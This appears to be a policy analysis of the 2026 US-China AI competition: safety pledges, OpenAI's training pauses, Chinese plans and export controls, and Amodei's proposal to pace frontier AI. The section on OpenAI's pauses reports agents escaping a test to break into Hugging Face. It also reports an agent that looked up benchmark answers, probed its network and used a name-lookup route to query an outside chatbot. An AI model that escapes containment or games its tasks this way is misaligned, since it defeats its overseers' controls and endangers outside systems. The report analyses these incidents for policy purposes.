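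Only one of the five changes from 2025 and early 2026 came with a clear reference to a Chinese company:

| Change | Date | Rivals named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises earlier releases | January 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Google DeepMind makes some protections depend on others | February 2025 | None |
| OpenAI reportedly shortens testing | April 2025 | Google, Meta and xAI in City AM; DeepSeek in TechBriefly |
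| OpenAI adds its clause about careless rivals | April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | February 2026 | None |

That change also had the least visible effect. Competition among American companies is enough to explain the others. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that commercial pressure can damage safety without an arms race. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

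### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI was becoming more careful. On 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. If a close Chinese rival makes American companies careless, the effect should have been strong that summer. On 21 July, five days after K3's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "a pretty good model" and said he had seen estimates that China was as little as four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 'pretty good'*.

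The week before that disclosure, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as what the framework required. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not finished the update.

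On 18 August OpenAI announced the first of the two pauses. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and learn from their scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company used the time to isolate its models better from the internet and to extend its monitoring to all such training and testing of its stronger models with tools. It said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to the race models, a leader with close rivals should be unable to take this kind of precaution.

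*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Six months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its own promise because it thought acting alone made little sense.

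The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a known benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked there for the answer. That failed too, so it began testing its network connection. It found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot confirmed that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent 18 more questions.

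The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In its safety case, a written argument that its precautions were sufficient, OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI abandoned the run permanently and paused all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

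By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so the delays were not long.

The two pauses together lasted 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead. That figure overstates the ground OpenAI gave up, because the August pause covered only part of its work, but it leaves out the largest training run. OpenAI also took a risk with a closer rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to list their shares at the time.

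Two escapes, a threshold in OpenAI's own policy, and probably pressure from its staff led to the pause. None of these involved China. Several senior safety staff had left, including the head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

The pauses do not fully refute the race models, because OpenAI may have thought it had room to slow down. Brockman said in July that the company still had "a huge advantage" from its computing power and years of research, and its managers knew how capable Astra was when outsiders did not. A company in that position might pause for two weeks but not for six months. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on "market pressures". Chinese competition could therefore have shortened the pauses without preventing them.

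### How careful Chinese developers are

The argument against a unilateral pause assumes that someone less careful will take the lead. Tests of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models support the "less careful" part of that assumption. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge, but Britain's AISI found a similar weakness in Moonshot's K3 when it tested the model with CAISI in 2026.

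Chinese companies look somewhat better judged by their published commitments. Z.ai signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but Z.ai missed the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on their safety practices, failed both DeepSeek and Z.ai in July 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that DeepSeek failed again a year later, but so did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The highest grade was only a C+, which went to Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important promises. The grades depend partly on what a company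 publishes, so one that tests its models thoroughly without publishing anything about it would do badly.

All three companies with failing grades were behind the leaders, roughly as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for followers of any nationality. But smaller companies also have fewer people to write safety policies, which would produce the same pattern even if they weren't taking extra risks to catch up.

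American companies therefore have some reason to worry about careless Chinese developers, but xAI, an American competitor, was careless too. Even if every Chinese developer adopted Anthropic's standards, xAI could still release Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals if xAI were close to building a highly capable model. The main difference is that the Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Safeguards on such models offer little protection against someone determined to remove them, so the most important precaution is to test for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to publish.

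### Evidence from inside the companies

A company's internal records might show what it would have done without Chinese competition, which public statements cannot. The most useful records would be dated release plans from just before and just after the releases of R1 and K3, along with the testing schedule for each model. If OpenAI's plan for a model allowed two weeks of testing as of 19 January 2025 but only one week as of 29 January, DeepSeek's release of R1 would be the most likely explanation. If the same records showed that OpenAI cut testing just as much after strong releases by Google or Anthropic, the cause would be competition in general.

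Drafts of the competitor clauses and minutes of the meetings that approved them would also help, because someone presumably asked which competitor the clauses were for. The companies' private estimates of their lead over Chinese developers would help too, and may have been quite different from the four months Brockman mentioned.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over emails and schedules, some of which could become public. However, California has to show that OpenAI put speed first, and doesn't particularly need to establish whom it was trying to beat.

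OpenAI also agreed that month to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work with its internal systems and talk to its researchers. The organisations will study whether its models behave properly and whether its monitoring works, so the reasons for release dates are mostly outside their brief. Even if an employee told them that OpenAI had cut a test short because of a Chinese model, they might be unable to report it. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

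## Whether China is racing: plans, spending and statements

China competes hard with the United States to sell AI, put it to use and make its own chips, and the Chinese army wants AI for its weapons. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI before the Americans do. Its main AI plans focus on spreading the technology through the economy, and it has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project. American policy has given China stronger reasons to make its own chips, but so far it does not seem to have provoked the race to AGI that many Americans believe in.

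### What the plans say about AGI

China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It suggests using AI for crop breeding, housekeeping, elderly care and bidding for public contracts. It also aims for the adoption rate of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but doesn't specify what total these percentages refer to. The devices include AI-equipped phones and cars, so replacing an old phone could count towards the target.

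The initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. This is weak evidence by itself, because a policy on using AI has little reason to discuss AGI. The State Council also asked for better models, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which an AGI project would need.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, is a better test because it sets national goals for the whole economy up to 2030. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. AGI appears in part of one sentence, which says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

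Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy. It takes "explore" to mean either that Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or that it does not want to tie its strategy to a disputed idea. But in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum discussion, one participant replied that the same Chinese phrase had been in the country's AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" might be a better translation. If so, the plan may not refer to AGI in the American sense.

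Euclera's English translation of the plan lists AI first among eight frontier fields, ahead of quantum technology, nuclear fusion and polar exploration. The AI entry covers chips, software, model design, data security and research on how models reach their decisions. A "brain-inspired general intelligence system" appears under brain science, next to treatments for brain disease. Chinese planners evidently want AI that is more general, but they treat it as one research goal among many.

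### Why analysts see a plan for wide use

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He thought the AI+ Initiative matched how Chinese leaders had imagined the technology six years earlier. Kyle Chan of Brookings said Chinese developers were racing, but along "other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". He attributed this to Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints.

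The constraints suggest another reading, that China would race to AGI if it could. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly said that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money. Her explanation could hold even if the Chinese government were interested in AGI.

But some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both believe true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If their view is influential, spending on robots is partly spending on AGI, and the line between using AI widely and pursuing AGI is less clear than Sheehan and Chan suggest.

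Other analysts of the Five-Year Plan saw much the same priorities. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that Beijing was treating AI as a general-purpose technology rather than focusing only on the frontier. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, summed up the plan's aims as self-reliance, diffusion and "a lot of hype". In October 2026 the State Council still said that practical use should lead technical innovation, according to Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, though it also wanted better algorithms and closer planning of computing power and electricity.

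### How Xi describes the competition

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whereas American advocates of racing prefer to compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The three technologies Xi named all changed whole economies, and no country kept any of them to itself.

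Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He wanted AI to remain under human control and asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not name the United States but clearly meant it. In January 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had accused the United States of the same when it tightened its AI export rules, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025).

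Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. Thirty countries would get an AI weather-warning system, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization was based in Shanghai. These are moves in a contest over whose technology and rules the rest of the world adopts. David Sacks defined winning the race in the same terms. Because Xi was speaking to foreign guests, the speech is poor evidence of secret intentions, but it fits China's domestic plans.

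Chinese officials have also become more confident. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), said that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. In the new plan, China promises "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

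### Companies with AGI ambitions

The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's main goal, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In September 2026 it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). By comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

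There is good reason to take this seriously. These companies' models trail the best public American ones by months, and at least some of their leaders seem to want AGI for its own sake. But Alibaba is also a cloud company with customers to serve and Chinese competitors to beat, so its spending should be judged by the same test as Amazon's or Microsoft's. It would probably have built many of these data centres even if no American company were pursuing AGI.

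A company's ambition to build AGI doesn't show that its government has a national programme, either. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build AGI while some of Trump's advisers doubted that it was near. A state that was short of chips and serious about reaching AGI first would probably pool them, but Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do so. A government could easily deny its ambitions in public, but it would find it much harder to hide the transfer of tens of thousands of chips from competing companies to one project.

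According to Janes, China's Five-Year Plan makes it a priority for the People's Liberation Army to move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. American planners have good reason to worry about this, whatever Beijing thinks of AGI. But drones and targeting software don't need superintelligence, and the Pentagon is buying them too.

### Chinese and American spending in dollars

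At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, Alibaba's pledge is worth about $53 billion, or roughly $18 billion a year.

| Spending | Amount in dollars |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's pledge, three years from 2025 | $53 billion |
| Third Chinese state chip fund, set up in 2024 (344 billion yuan) | $48 billion |
| American CHIPS Act of 2022 | $53 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | $359 billion |
| The same four companies, 2026 forecast | $720–740 billion |

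At their third-quarter 2026 rate, the four American companies would match Alibaba's three-year total in a little over three weeks. ByteDance and Tencent also spend heavily, but even if the rest of the Chinese industry spent five times as much as Alibaba, China's total would be about $106 billion a year, less than a third of what the four American companies spent in 2025.

Chinese start-ups have also raised much less money than American ones, though the available comparison is crude. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

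State support for chips is much more even. The Chinese fund and the CHIPS Act are similar in size, and the Chinese figure leaves out local subsidies and cheap loans from state banks. Comparisons at exchange rates also understate Chinese spending, because engineers and buildings cost less in China, but this explains little of the gap in data centre spending, because much of that money goes on chips.

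China's low spending on AI is better evidence of its constraints than of its intentions, because export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best American chips. They might spend much more if they could buy those chips.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, argues in a 2026 book chapter that the race to a decisive advantage is a dangerous fiction. He does not deny that the US and China compete, but he says the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

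He calls the fiction dangerous because believing it could make it true. Americans who believe in the race restrict China's access to chips, reject safety rules and announce that they mean to dominate. Chinese leaders then have reason to fear what the United States would do with superintelligence, and may start the crash programme the Americans had imagined, which would make it look as if the Americans had been right from the start.

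Rendall and colleagues adopt this argument in their October 2026 paper. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They also compare technology companies to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats.

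These sources are not independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that research and his chapter. The readings by Sheehan, Trivium China and the German Marshall Fund are stronger evidence because they come from people who study Chinese policy directly.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. First, the United States could lose. Second, the race could lead to war, because both governments might let AI speed up or even take over nuclear decisions, and each might fear that the other was about to gain the power to disarm it. Third, people could lose control of a superintelligence that nobody had taken the time to make safe.

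A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction is unlikely to bomb a data centre to prevent it, especially when the owner has nuclear weapons. The risk of war rises if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where the United States and China might fight.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could impose its terms without unacceptable consequences, and that it would then choose to use the lead for safety. They doubt that the Trump administration would make that choice. They propose instead that the United States share methods for controlling AI even without an agreement,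 as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Companies might be less willing to share, since a method that makes a model obey its developer can also make it a better product.

### Intentions can change

The best reply to all this is that the American government should judge China by what it could do, not by what it now intends. Governments can change their minds in months, and can lie about what they want. If a small lead in AGI might prove decisive, an American government that waited for proof of a Chinese crash programme could find out too late.

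China's record partly supports this reply. AI agents had become popular only a few months before the Five-Year Plan appeared, but planners still included them, which Trivium China cites as an example of a "sometimes startling" speed of response. Beijing also eased its crackdown on technology companies after ChatGPT showed that China was behind. China already has several companies with strong models and AGI ambitions, which a state programme could build on.

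Even if China decided to race, it would still need chips. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and as of 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶. The government could order a fivefold increase at any time, but factories that make advanced chips take years to build. Capability therefore changes more slowly than intentions, and the United States would probably have some warning. The possibility that China might decide to race supports chip controls and close attention to Chinese data centres, but it is a weaker argument against a safety rule that delays American companies by a few weeks.

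Chinese leaders could reason in the same way. American companies have better models and far more computing power, and the American government has said in writing that it seeks global dominance. If capability were all that mattered, Beijing would probably have begun a crash programme already. Either it doesn't reason this way, or it lacks the chips for such a programme.

### Has American policy made China race?

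The claim that belief in an AI arms race is self-fulfilling is hard to test because Chinese officials rarely explain their decisions in public. The best evidence would be a decision that officials attribute to American AI policy and that China probably wouldn't have made otherwise. Several decisions nearly meet this standard, but most are about chips and trade.

Around the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request in 2018. The fear of detention is a reaction to American conduct, and the fear of leaks is more simply explained by DeepSeek, which had just shown that Chinese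 companies had secrets worth protecting. China did not publish an order, so neither motive is certain.

The drive for domestic chips is the strongest case, though it began long before the American controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and a second in 2019. The third, in 2024, was the first since the United States cut off the best AI chips, and it was about as large as the first two combined. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since those controls, but that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. In Euclera's translation, the plan promises "unconventional measures" for decisive breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. China would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls made the need urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best American products.

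American rhetoric may have influenced Chinese policy at least once. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so the insult may have affected only when regulators acted.

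China sometimes says openly that it is retaliating. On 9 October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to an American rule of 29 September, which had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The dispute was about trade, and the spokesman's reasons had nothing to do with AGI.

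The belief in a race has been partly self-fulfilling, because it helped to produce the chip controls, which pushed China harder towards technological independence. There is no comparable link between American talk about AGI and a Chinese AGI programme, and there is little sign that such a programme exists.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. They would ban 14 of the 40 from export and require a licence for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk, the rules for large models would apply to any model that meets one of three conditions:

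- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. The controls would cover a model's weights, source code and training methods. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, even though the controls were only a draft.

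The proposed export restrictions on AI look like the kind of technology control that Rendall and colleagues said was missing, but the exemptions suggest that the government is not trying to keep its best AI secret until it reaches AGI. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the restrictions would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, making it easy to publish model weights. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, and members of Xi's new cooperation organisation would get extra help.

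The ministry said that the controls were not aimed at any country. It warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use some of the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and said that AI must remain under human control. It also pointed out that all the major economies already had export controls of some kind, which was the closest it came to citing American policy.

China did copy the American method. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and, ChinaTalk notes, in a later American export rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. Another provision would require a licence when a foreign company takes control of restricted Chinese technology. China had already forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and this provision would give China a firmer legal basis for stopping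 such deals.

China had reacted directly to the United States before. In August 2020 it added some AI technologies to the same export list, including the kind that recommends videos to users. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* dates this to three weeks after an executive order by Trump, who was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. But in December 2022, two months after the American chip controls, China proposed to relax some of these restrictions. If China had been matching each American step in an AI race, we would expect it to have tightened them instead.

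Analysts disagree about the 2026 draft. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought it might be a response to Western countries' demands for technological sovereignty, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing was targeting industries in which China holds a growing edge. Etzcorn's explanation fits the list better because it also accounts for the solar technology, which has no part in a race to AGI.

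The export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The case that China is not racing to AGI would be much weaker if the final version dropped the exemption for open-source releases, or if the government began to move chips from private companies into a state laboratory.

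## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow down so that safety work could keep up. He argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, so the perceived lead would limit how careful they could be. Later estimates suggest that the United States could slow down more than this rule implies, because Chinese developers depend on American work and have far fewer chips. But Trump rejected the idea while saying that America was ahead, so a lead isn't enough to make a government willing to slow down.

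### Amodei's reasons and plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The damage was small, but he warned that in six to 12 months equally misaligned but more capable agents might hijack computers across the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

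Amodei still thinks that the pause campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

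Pacing, as he uses the word, does not stop training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access an employee would have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
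3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

### The lead as a limit

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

Under Amodei's rule, the time gained by slowing down can never exceed the American lead, however slowly the Americans go. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. In that time the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress and gain seven extra months for safety work. With a one-month lead, roughly what some people in Washington inferred from Kimi K3, the same slowdown would have to end after two months.

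Most careful tests in 2026 put America's lead over China at about four to eight months, which is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. On his assumptions, America would also need either a slowdown in China or a bigger lead.

In his essay about caution, Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls, because he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", to give them "breathing room". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

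Anthropic had been asking for most of this for years. Amodei drew the same conclusion about chips from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. That December, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic again urged the United States not to waste its lead in computing power. Amodei would therefore have wanted chip controls with or without a slowdown, but his purpose for them had changed. In 2025 he had hoped that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, and now he proposed to give up some of that lead for safety.

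### Support from rivals, refusal from Washington

Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

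Trump rejected the proposal. He said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. He called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, saying that the companies should answer for what they build but that America had to stay ahead. Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for both Johnson's and Bessent's statements.

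Amodei had proposed pacing, not the moratorium that Johnson rejected. Trump's objection was more relevant, but Amodei also thought that America must not fall behind. Amodei and Trump disagreed about whether America could give up any of its lead, and Trump did not say how much would be too much. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Beijing disliked the plan for the opposite reason. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to talk of a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

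Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, collected criticism from Chinese experts. One, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China eventually while openly trying to hold it back. This criticism is fair, because chip controls may give American companies more time but also make the Chinese government less likely to join the global agreement that Amodei wants. Another, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". That was too cynical, because OpenAI had already paused some training in August and paused again four days after Ma's remark appeared.

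### Xi in Washington and the AI dialogue

Xi Jinping's state visit went ahead from 23 to 25 September. AI companies and members of Congress had urged Trump to use it to pursue a safety framework. On the morning of their meeting, Trump ruled out limits, posting that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

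The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither commits anyone to slow down, but the channel could still be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Without a channel, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An investor quoted in the same article wanted to know whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer the calls.

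On 10 November Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks. The leaders promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

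Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

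There is no good evidence that Amodei's essay caused the rule. He had asked for action on remote access in September, but so had others, and alleged chip smuggling was already under scrutiny. The essay probably had little to do with the dialogue either. Xi's trip returned Trump's visit in May, and the summer's hacking incidents gave both governments a more obvious reason to talk.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. Goldstein and Salib, however, had expected cooperation to become more attractive as the two countries became more evenly matched. Chan's explanation is plausible for talks that did not require America to slow down, but Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

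### If China has less to follow

Amodei's rule is based on the assumption that Chinese developers would progress at the same pace if American ones slowed down. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk challenged this assumption, estimating that China was about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to build on.

The estimate starts with a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used limited evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk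 suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it slightly more. For example, American companies pay a premium for the newest training data, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

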